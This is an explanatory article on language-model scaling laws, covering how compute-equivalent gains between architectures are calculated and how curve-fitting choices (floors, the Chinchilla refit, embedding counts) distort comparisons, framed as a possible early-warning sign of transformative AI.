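# Scaling-curve comparisons between AI architectures as an early sign of transformative capability

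## What is a scaling curve, and why compare two of them?

A scaling curve is a graph of how an AI model's error falls as the computation used to train it grows. To draw one, researchers train models of the same design with different amounts of computation and plot each model's error against the amount used. For language models, the points tend to lie close enough to a smooth line that developers plan large training runs by extending the line from small ones.

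Different designs can have different scaling curves. If a new design improved faster with computation than the designs in use, small experiments might reveal this well before anyone had paid for a model large enough for the advantage to matter. This suggests that comparing curves could give early warning of AI powerful enough to transform the economy and society.

### Compute, tokens and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its architecture is the plan of calculations that use those parameters. It does not include the number of parameters, the training data or the training recipe. A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens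 so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

Loss is the average error of these predictions on text held back from training. For language models, the error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the average of these errors is called the cross-entropy. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 3, the right token typically gets a probability of about 5%, and at a loss of 2, about 13.5%.

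Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each parameter requires about six operations per training token, two to run the token through the network and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

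### The power law

Over a wide range of budgets, a simple formula fits the curve well:

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Even an ideal predictor would often be unsure of the next word in a text, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as this remaining uncertainty, the entropy of natural text. The rest of the loss is reducible. It is proportional to the coefficient k, so halving k halves it at every compute budget. The exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks, with each tenfold increase in compute multiplying it by 10^(-a). Plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss is a straight line whose steepness is a and whose height is set by k.

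The exponents are small, and small changes in them matter a lot. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their language models' loss with an exponent of about 0.050 and no floor. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. With an exponent of 0.10, halving it would take about a thousand times the compute. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) likewise states that the exponent "matters a great deal" for anyone who wants very low loss from neural networks that fit scientific data.

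The exponent on compute combines two others, one for model size and one for data. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each compute budget C has a split between parameters and tokens that minimises loss, and the losses at these splits form the compute-optimal frontier. Along it, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), so the size and data terms both shrink as C^(−a), where a = αβ/(α+β). An architecture could therefore have a steeper curve because it benefits more from extra parameters or because it benefits more from extra text.

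The modern study of these curves began at Baidu, where Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of processor time to measure how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), reported power laws in all four areas, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 rather than the 0.5 or 1 they expected from theory. Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the pattern to model size and compute, and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had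 a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that others have since replicated the near-equal growth, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula covers only part of the curve. Hestness and colleagues describe a first region where a model has too little data to do much better than guessing, then the power law, then a plateau at the floor. There is no agreed explanation for why the middle region follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls this an open question for cross-entropy. Extending the straight line therefore means trusting an observed pattern without a settled theory of when it should break.

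### The architectures

Minor design changes barely move the curve. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed only slightly. The comparisons of interest are between a handful of architecture families, which have larger differences.

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, dates from the 1990s and was the standard language model until about 2017. It reads tokens in order and stores information from them in a fixed-size memory. Each step needs the result of the one before, which makes training hard to spread over many processors.

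The transformer replaced an architecture that relied on a running memory. It uses self-attention, in which every token draws directly on the tokens before it, with weights that depend on their content. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that self-attention made training highly parallel, but that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

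A mixture of experts is usually a transformer with some of its layers split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so the number of parameters can grow enormously without a proportional rise in computation, as *Speed Always Wins* (2025) explains.

Linear-time recurrent models, such as linear attention and state space models, return to a compressed running memory but can be trained in parallel. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But as Tan and colleagues point out, they can no longer look up individual earlier tokens, so many recent systems are hybrids that keep some attention layers for that purpose.

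Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to models from 2019 and 2020 such as the Universal Transformer; looping allows deeper computation without a proportional increase in parameters. Looped models also show why compute is the fair axis for a comparison. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) found that a looped model with 410 million parameters, running its block four times, performed about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million. The looped model therefore does better when performance is plotted against size, but it took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion parameters, so it does worse when performance is plotted against compute.

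### Four ways in which two curves can differ

Suppose an established architecture has a floor of 1.5, a coefficient of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.10, with compute counted in multiples of a small experimental budget. The table gives the loss at four budgets for this architecture and four imaginary rivals. All the numbers are invented.

| Architecture | What differs | 1× | 100× | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
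|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | | 3.50 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Constant shift | k = 1.6 | 3.10 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Steeper slope | a = 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Lower floor | E = 1.2 | 3.20 | 2.46 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Flattening | leaves the power law | 3.30 | 2.70 | 2.55 | 2.50 |

With the constant shift, the established architecture needs about nine times the compute to catch up at any scale. That advantage is worth a great deal of money, but a small experiment already shows its full size.

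With the steeper slope, the rival's advantage grows with compute. It has no advantage at the smallest budget, but at 100× that budget it reaches a loss for which the established architecture needs ten times as much compute. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, is a hundred at 10,000× and a thousand at 1,000,000×. A steeper curve can even start at a higher loss and still overtake the other. If this one had started at a loss of 3.90, it would have crossed the established curve at around 40×, and anyone who stopped before that would have rejected the architecture.

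A lower floor gives a fixed gap in loss, 0.30 here, and once the rival drops below 1.5, the architecture with the higher floor can't catch up at any scale. This category is slightly suspect, because if E really is the entropy of text, two architectures that learn from the same text should share it. An apparent difference in floors probably comes from the architectures or the fit. A lower floor is also easy to confuse with a steeper slope. From 100× onward, the rows for the two never differ by more than 0.05, even though the steeper-slope row approaches 1.5 and the lower-floor row approaches 1.2.

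The flattening rival leads at the two smallest budgets and then stalls, which can't be predicted from its early points. The reverse case matters for forecasting, where the established architecture stalls and a newcomer's curve keeps falling.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the scaling curve of ordinary left-to-right language models as a reference and compares other designs with it by exponent and by constant-factor gap.

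### The proposal

Transformative AI usually means AI able to change the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collects four definitions. Two make this comparison, another requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and the loosest covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The choice of definition matters for an early-warning sign because AI might meet the loosest one long before the strictest.

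In the strongest case for the proposal, the established architecture would become transformative only at a thousand times the compute of the largest training run so far, so a forecaster who extends its curve will put the date many years off. A rival with a steeper slope might get there with compute that already exists. In the table, for example, the steeper architecture at a million times the starting budget matches the established one at a billion. The rival's advantage would look modest in small runs, where it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten or not at all. But someone who measured both slopes in those runs could calculate the thousandfold advantage before anyone had trained a model at the larger scale.

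Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain" as transformers were over LSTMs, though Altman did not claim to have found it.

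The proposal works only if the difference in slope is real, it persists, lower loss brings capability, and someone sees the difference early enough. Even if each condition has a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 24%.

There is good reason to doubt that such differences in slope are real. Hestness and colleagues found that better models shifted the error without changing the exponent, and Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, concluded from dozens of papers that the scaling of loss is relatively independent of architecture. An apparent difference can also come from the training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, whatever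 its length. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and helped lead them to conclude that model size should grow faster than data. Developers followed the resulting advice for about two years. Since this happened with the field's main architecture, a comparison could easily show a false difference in slope when inventors tune their new architecture carefully but not the baseline.

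A real difference must then hold across the range that matters, which may be many times wider than the range anyone has measured. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that the curve has to flatten before it reaches zero. Villalobos cites work that found breaks in the trend hard to predict from smaller scales.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable for capability. A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random differs by less than 0.02 bits per character from one that always gets it right. Errors of logic or common sense add even less to the loss, so Gwern reasons that a model that stops making them must have learned something hard. He admits that before GPT-3 the argument had felt too much like a magic trick. A model with higher loss can also be better at some tasks. Le and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment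 with two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Both ran 24 layers, but one did so by looping 12 layers twice. The looped model's loss was about 0.07 higher, yet it averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the other model.

Finally, someone has to plot both curves and understand them while there is still time to act. Small experiments are cheap, which makes early detection easier. But a developer who believes the curve has a strong reason to move quickly to a large training run, and the only warning is the time this takes. How long that would be depends partly on how suddenly AI progress can accelerate, which forecasters dispute, and partly on whether the people who have the curves share them.

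## How much is a steeper curve worth?

It is hard to say how much a drop in loss from 2.30 to 2.14 matters, so researchers usually convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old architecture needs to match the new one. If the two curves have different slopes, this gain depends on where along the curves researchers measure it.

### The formula

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain in compute efficiency as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Older estimates usually gave one number for all scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the transformer's gain between 3 and 46, and part of that range may be real variation with scale rather than uncertainty.

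Suppose the old method's loss is E + k1·C^(-a1) and the new method's is E + k2·C^(-a2), with the same floor E. At equal loss the floor cancels:

k1·C^(-a1) = k2·(C/f)^(-a2)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (k1/k2)^(1/a2) · C^(1 − a1/a2)

When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is (k1/k2)^(1/a) at every scale. For the constant-shift rival in the earlier table, this is (2.0/1.6)^10, or about nine. NESTOR, a mixture-of-experts transformer that also sends each token through only part of its attention layers, is close to the equal-exponent case. Chu, Pai and Ma trained it at four sizes (*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, 2026) and found that its exponent agreed to three digits with that of an ordinary mixture of experts. They estimate that the ordinary model needs 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute to match NESTOR, and 1.22 times at the largest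 size.

When a2 is larger than a1, the gain grows as a power of compute. This is a scale-dependent gain. The formula is simpler if the curves cross at some budget C0, because the coefficients then drop out:

f(C) = (C/C0)^(1 − a1/a2)

For example, exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, which are invented but realistic in size, give a power of 1 − 5/6, or one sixth. The table gives reducible loss as a fraction of its value at the crossover.

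| Compute | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 × C0 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 × C0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 × C0 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 32 |

At a million times C0, the new method's reducible loss is only 13% lower, but this is worth a factor of ten in compute because the exponents are small. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares power laws by the ratio of their errors, which is itself a power law in compute. The gain is that ratio, old over new, raised to the power 1/a2, and here 1/a2 is almost 17. An error of 1% in the measured ratio therefore changes the gain by about 18%.

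It also makes the distance between two loss curves a poor guide to the gain. In the earlier table, the constant-shift rival's lead in loss shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 as compute grows, while its gain stays at nine. The steeper rival's lead shrinks from 0.30 at 10,000 times the starting budget to 0.25 at a million times, even though its gain is still rising.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by plotting the gain itself against the standard transformer's compute. A flat line then means a better coefficient, and a rising line means a better exponent. For a transformer that gets deeper partway through training, the measured gain was 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20. By the formula above, an exponent only about 4% larger than the standard transformer's is enough to produce that rise.

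A gain can depend on scale even when architectures have the same scaling exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates what developers lost by following Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size instead of Hoffmann and colleagues'. The two recipes perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe is better at larger compute budgets, but the gain is less than tenfold over much of the range in use today. Hardware can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant that helps small models very little and large ones much more.

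### Converting a gain into years

If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, a gain of f is worth log f / log g years of scaling. If compute grows fourfold a year, to pick a rate for illustration, the gain of 3.2 is worth ten months and the gain of ten about 20 months. A better architecture saves more time when compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, the gain of ten would be worth 3.3 years.

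Suppose the largest training runs are at the crossover today and compute grows at a steady rate. By the formula, if the old method would need t years to reach some loss, the new one needs t·a1/a2 years, whatever the growth rate. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the new method takes ten years to reach a loss that takes the old one twelve, and with 0.10 and 0.15 it takes eight.

The effect on a forecast is smaller than a tenfold or hundredfold gain suggests. Improving the exponent by a fifth would be an important result for anyone who trains models, but it would shorten a twelve-year forecast by only two years. A steeper slope changes a forecast most when the target is far away, which is also when the extrapolation is least certain.

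If the crossover lies well below the compute that developers already use, a developer who switches architectures gets the whole accumulated gain at once. If that gain is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute, the first large training run gives the same boost as five years of fourfold annual growth. A forecaster watching only compute growth would see nothing unusual before that run.

### Saving compute and reaching new results

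Two claims about a new architecture are easy to confuse: that it matches the old architecture's result with a tenth of the compute, and that the old architecture can't match the new one's result even with ten times the compute.

A new architecture might match the old one's result with a tenth of the compute, and it might also beat the old one when the old one gets ten times the compute. With a constant gain of ten, only the first is true, because ten times the compute brings the old architecture exactly level. With a steeper slope, both can be true. In the worked example, when both architectures get a million times C0, the new one could match the old one's result with a tenth of that budget. But the new architecture's own result is better, and the compute gap widens as results improve. To reach that result, the old architecture needs (C/C0)^(a2/a1 − 1) times as much compute, which is about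 16 times.

So a gain means little without the loss or budget at which it was measured. The gains quoted with the first table of architectures start from the new architecture's budget, so the steeper rival's gain at a budget of a million was a factor of 1,000. If the old method has the budget of a million instead, the gain is a factor of 100.

The saving is easier to measure because the old result already exists. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 the most efficient image classifier needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown thought this figure might strongly understate progress because it leaves out how much compute older methods would have needed to reach new abilities. They guessed that DQN, an early game-playing system, could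 easily have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more than that, to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the choice of target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy was falling. Using the same classifiers and years for both targets, they estimated that it halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%, which was close to the best result at the time.

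A method can also save compute without making anything new possible. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But someone has to train the teacher first, and distilling it doesn't give the developer with the largest compute budget a better model than it had before. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This rate of saving could be very high even if the most capable models were improving slowly.

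Transformative AI would be a result that no existing system has reached, so an early warning depends on how much compute the old architecture would need to reach it. A steeper curve saves more compute as loss falls, so the saving at today's best loss understates the saving at that point.

### When the floors differ

The derivation assumed that both methods have the same floor. If the old method's floor is higher, no number of years of scaling will bring its loss below that floor, so the gain at any lower loss is infinite.

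The lower-floor rival in the earlier table, with a floor of 1.2 against 1.5, shows how the gain grows. At the starting budget, the established architecture needs five times as much compute to match the rival. At 100 times that budget it needs 15 times as much, at 10,000 times about 110, and at a million times about 8,900. Once the rival has about 170 million times the starting budget, its loss falls below the established architecture's floor of 1.5, and the gain becomes infinite. But the saving is always finite, because the rival can match any result of the established architecture with a finite amount of compute.

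An infinite gain would be the most valuable early sign, but there is good reason to distrust one that comes from a fitted curve. Architectures that learn from the same text should have the same loss floor, so Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for both LSTMs and transformers, and their separate fits came out close to that. They also note that two analyses of Hoffmann and colleagues' data put the floor at 1.69 and 1.8. That difference of 0.11 came from fitting the same runs twice, and a difference that size between two architectures would produce an infinite gain at some loss levels.

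The NESTOR results show the same problem in the opposite direction. Chu and colleagues fitted a slightly lower floor for NESTOR than for the ordinary mixture of experts. Taken literally, the fit implies that an advantage of about 20% eventually becomes infinite. It is much more likely that the two share a floor and that the fit can't distinguish a small difference in the floor from one in the coefficient.

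A higher floor is more believable when the old architecture lacks an ability that extra size doesn't supply, for example because its memory is too small for the task. But then its curve would probably bend away from the power law, so the formula would no longer describe it.

### The choice of baseline

The gain compares two methods, so the rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm but more compute each year. Their gain over LSTMs, which have a lower measured exponent, grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about two, so its growth rate is zero.

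Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the same point with a thought experiment in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only scale up until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold over that range of compute, the usual measurement would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though nobody had improved them.

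It is uncertain how much of the real history this explains. The flat line against ordinary transformers depends on a rough estimate from the literature that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the line against ordinary transformers should rise somewhat too. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. Better training data can probably explain that improvement, since it doesn't fit with scaling up an old invention.

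To serve as an early warning, a scaling comparison should use the best architecture that developers already train at scale as its baseline. Even an enormous gain over LSTMs isn't evidence that progress over the next few years will be faster than the trend, because the trend already includes that gain. A new architecture's modest gain over current transformers might be evidence of faster progress if the gain grows with scale.

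A forecast can use either the transformer or the LSTM as its baseline, provided it uses that architecture's own scaling curve. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so models move down the transformer's curve at that rate. Measured on the LSTM's flatter curve, the same improvement is equivalent to compute growing by a factor of 4.1 × 1.63, or about 6.7, a year. Adding the 63% from the LSTM comparison to the transformer's curve would count the same compute twice.

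## How are scaling curves fitted and compared fairly?

Every compute-equivalent gain depends on exponents and floors that researchers estimate from a limited number of training runs. These estimates are less certain than the smooth curves make them look. Researchers studying the same architecture, and sometimes the same runs, have found noticeably different slopes. A claim that two architectures have different slopes therefore needs careful checking.

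### Three ways to find the frontier

A fair comparison uses each architecture's compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss it can reach at each compute budget. Nobody can observe this frontier directly, because that would take a training run at every combination of model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the transformer's frontier in three ways, and later work has mostly borrowed from these methods.

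The envelope method uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues took models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They plotted the loss throughout every run against the compute spent so far, and at each of 1,500 budgets they picked the run with the lowest loss. This gets many points from each run. But the learning-rate schedule makes losses partway through a run too high, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' runs, and all the points Hoffmann and colleagues picked came from the last 15% of a run. Training each size only once and reading off the losses along the way will therefore place much of the frontier too high. The lowest of many noisy curves is also lowest partly by luck, which favours whichever architecture has more runs.

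To build an IsoFLOP profile, researchers train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, giving the larger models less data. The final losses form a valley when plotted against model size, and researchers fit a parabola to locate the bottom. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations. The method needs models on both sides of the bottom, and it takes a lot of compute because a whole set of runs yields one point on the frontier. Held and colleagues chose it anyway, with 85 models per dataset, because earlier work had found it more stable than fitting many unknowns at once. It also suits comparisons between architectures because the bottom of the valley is nearly flat, so a researcher who gets the best model size somewhat wrong still gets the lowest loss about right.

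The parametric method fits the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs. It can use even runs where model size and data are badly balanced, and it gives the slope of the frontier directly. But its estimates are reliable only if the formula accurately describes how loss depends on model size and data.

The three methods gave similar exponents for how fast model size should grow with compute (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46). But the parametric fit put the best model for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, well below Chinchilla's 70 billion.

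There is now fairly direct evidence that the formula is slightly wrong. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the Chinchilla runs one model size at a time, and the exponent on data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula has only one value for it. A small neural network trained to predict loss from N and D had about half the formula's error on held-out runs, but such a network has no exponents to compare.

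Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace the error to the plus sign between the two terms. Adding them implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In the runs they examined, extra data helped larger models more, and the formula did worst on models with far too much or too little data for their size. Their correction raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

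L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own grid of runs, this cut the average error in predicting three much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a bigger grid from other researchers, the error for the largest models barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%, though predictions improved clearly when only model size or only data went beyond the fitted range. These errors are large for a comparison, because in the earlier worked example a 5% error in the ratio of reducible losses changes the gain by more than a factor of two. Both architectures should at least have runs at the same combinations of size and data, so that the formula's errors are similar for both.

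### Inside the fit

A program fits the formula by searching for the five values that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compare the logarithms of the losses, so an error of 1% counts equally at a loss of 4 and at a loss of 2. They also use the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which stops a few failed runs from dominating the result. They set the boundary between small and large errors at about 0.1%, so a run that misses by 1% adds about a fifth as much to the total as it would under ordinary least squares.

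The measured frontier bends a little, so the formula can't match small and large runs equally well. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their fit treated the small runs as outliers and matched the large ones more closely. If two architectures' runs are spread differently across the range of sizes, their fitted slopes may describe different parts of the curve.

The search for the best-fitting values can also end on the wrong ones. Hoffmann and colleagues started theirs from a grid of 4,500 combinations to avoid poor solutions, but it still stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, reconstructed about 240 of the runs from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula.

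| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent on size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent on data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent on compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the total so small that the search stopped before reaching the best values, as one of the original team confirmed. The same fault made the error bars implausibly narrow. They put the exponent for how model size grows with compute between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that *Chinchilla Scaling* estimates would take about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refit agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the 20 tokens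 per parameter that they actually used for Chinchilla, so their practical advice still holds.

The exponent on compute rose by 15%, although the architecture, the text and the runs were the same. If these two exponents belonged to two architectures with a common floor, the gain formula would imply an advantage that grows sixfold as compute increases a millionfold.

Even a correct fit is noisy. The refit's standard errors on α and β are about 0.02 each, which gives the exponent on compute a standard error of about 0.007 if the two errors are roughly independent. With this many runs each, two architectures would need exponents about 11% apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and many interesting differences would be smaller than that.

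The noise is this large because a change in one unknown can offset a change in another. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They trained over 250 models with five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, and began by fitting the formula to each optimiser separately. They checked how stable the fits were by refitting with one run left out at a time. For AdamW, the standard optimiser, the coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, while α was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

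A and α can rise or fall together with little effect on the size term. The models ranged from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Raising α by 0.03 and multiplying A by 1.8 leaves the size term the same in the middle of that range and changes it by only about 5% at either end. Adjusting the other unknowns can offset much of that change. Many combinations of values therefore fit almost equally well, and one extra run can shift the best fit a long way.

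Slopes from separate fits can be badly misleading. Here the fits give an exponent on compute of 0.21 for AdamW and 0.14 for Scion, a newer optimiser, with floors of 2.11 and 1.80. Taken literally, this means AdamW improves much faster with compute but can never get near Scion's best loss. Since both optimisers trained the same models on the same text, it is much more likely that the fitting program paired a high floor with a steep slope for AdamW and a low floor with a gentle slope for Scion.

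### The floor changes the slope

Many studies leave out the floor. They plot total loss against compute on logarithmic scales and measure the slope of the best-fitting straight line. This gives a much smaller exponent than a fit with a floor, because part of the loss can't shrink.

The established architecture in the first table of this reference has a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.10. Over a millionfold increase in compute, its total loss falls from 3.50 to 2.00. A straight line between those two points on log-log axes has a slope of only 0.040. The constant-shift rival has the same floor and exponent, but its line has a slope of 0.035. Leaving out the floor therefore more than halves both estimated exponents and creates a false difference between them. The rival is the better architecture, but it appears to improve more slowly because the floor makes up more of its total loss.

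Real runs follow the same pattern. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) collects exponents from ten earlier studies and adds new ones. The table lists the cases that have a value for each kind of fit. Ferbach and colleagues read the points for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, off a chart.

| Training runs | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a fitted floor |
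|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| OpenAI's runs for predicting GPT-4's loss | 0.067 | 0.120 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, all parameters counted | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, embeddings left out | 0.043 | 0.065 |

Nearly every study that fits scaling curves without a floor reports an exponent of about 0.05, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 to work from 2025. The Chinchilla runs give about 0.16 when the fit includes a floor: 0.154 by the original fit, 0.178 by the refit and 0.16 by the neural-network method of Barkeshli and colleagues. Both numbers describe transformers, and the Chinchilla runs can give either one, depending on whether the fit includes a floor. A reader who compared 0.05 from one paper with 0.16 from another might wrongly conclude that the second paper's architecture improved three times as fast.

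Including a floor in both papers' fits doesn't by itself make their exponents comparable, because the exponent also depends on the floor's value. Ferbach and colleagues fitted their AdamW runs repeatedly, allowing a higher floor each time. The exponent was 0.048 with a floor of 0.01, 0.055 with a floor of 0.37, and 0.074 with a floor of 1.05. The data give little reason to prefer one of these fits over another, since a fit with no floor at all accounts for 99.3% of the variation in loss and the fit with the highest floor accounts for 99.7%. A curve with two slopes fitted even more closely, but that matters more for extrapolation than for comparison.

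The error can be just as large in the exponents for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a scaling curve to six models from Pythia, a public series of models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Dropping the floor from the fit cut the exponent on size almost in half and made the squared error nearly ten times larger. They conclude that a correct scaling curve should look curved on a log-log plot, and that a perfectly straight one is suspect.

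### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues recommend growing model size as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend C^0.50. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under Kaplan's law and 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

Besides blaming the learning-rate schedule, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to reveal the bend in the frontier. Later work has found that a difference in how the two groups counted parameters probably explains much of the gap.

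A language model has a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out when counting parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The table makes up most of a small model but very little of a large one. In the series that Ferbach and colleagues trained, the smallest model has 46 million parameters, 7 million of them outside the embeddings, and the largest has 2.6 billion, 2.4 billion of them outside. The largest model is 57 times the size of the smallest if embeddings are counted and 333 times if they aren't. Anyone who leaves them out will therefore find that the best model size grows faster with compute.

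Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with transformers of only two layers that read 100 tokens at a time, using the same learning-rate schedule throughout. When they counted embeddings, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as in Hoffmann's law. When they left embeddings out, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's figure. They credit two 2024 studies, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, with showing that embeddings account for a major part of the disagreement.

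Ferbach and colleagues report that Porian and colleagues found three causes of the gap: how operations were counted, how long the warm-up at the start of training lasted, and how the optimiser was tuned. Correcting all three moved the growth rate from C^0.88 to C^0.50. The schedule's contribution is less clear. It wasn't needed to produce the gap in two-layer models, but Barkeshli and colleagues say it may matter more in deeper ones.

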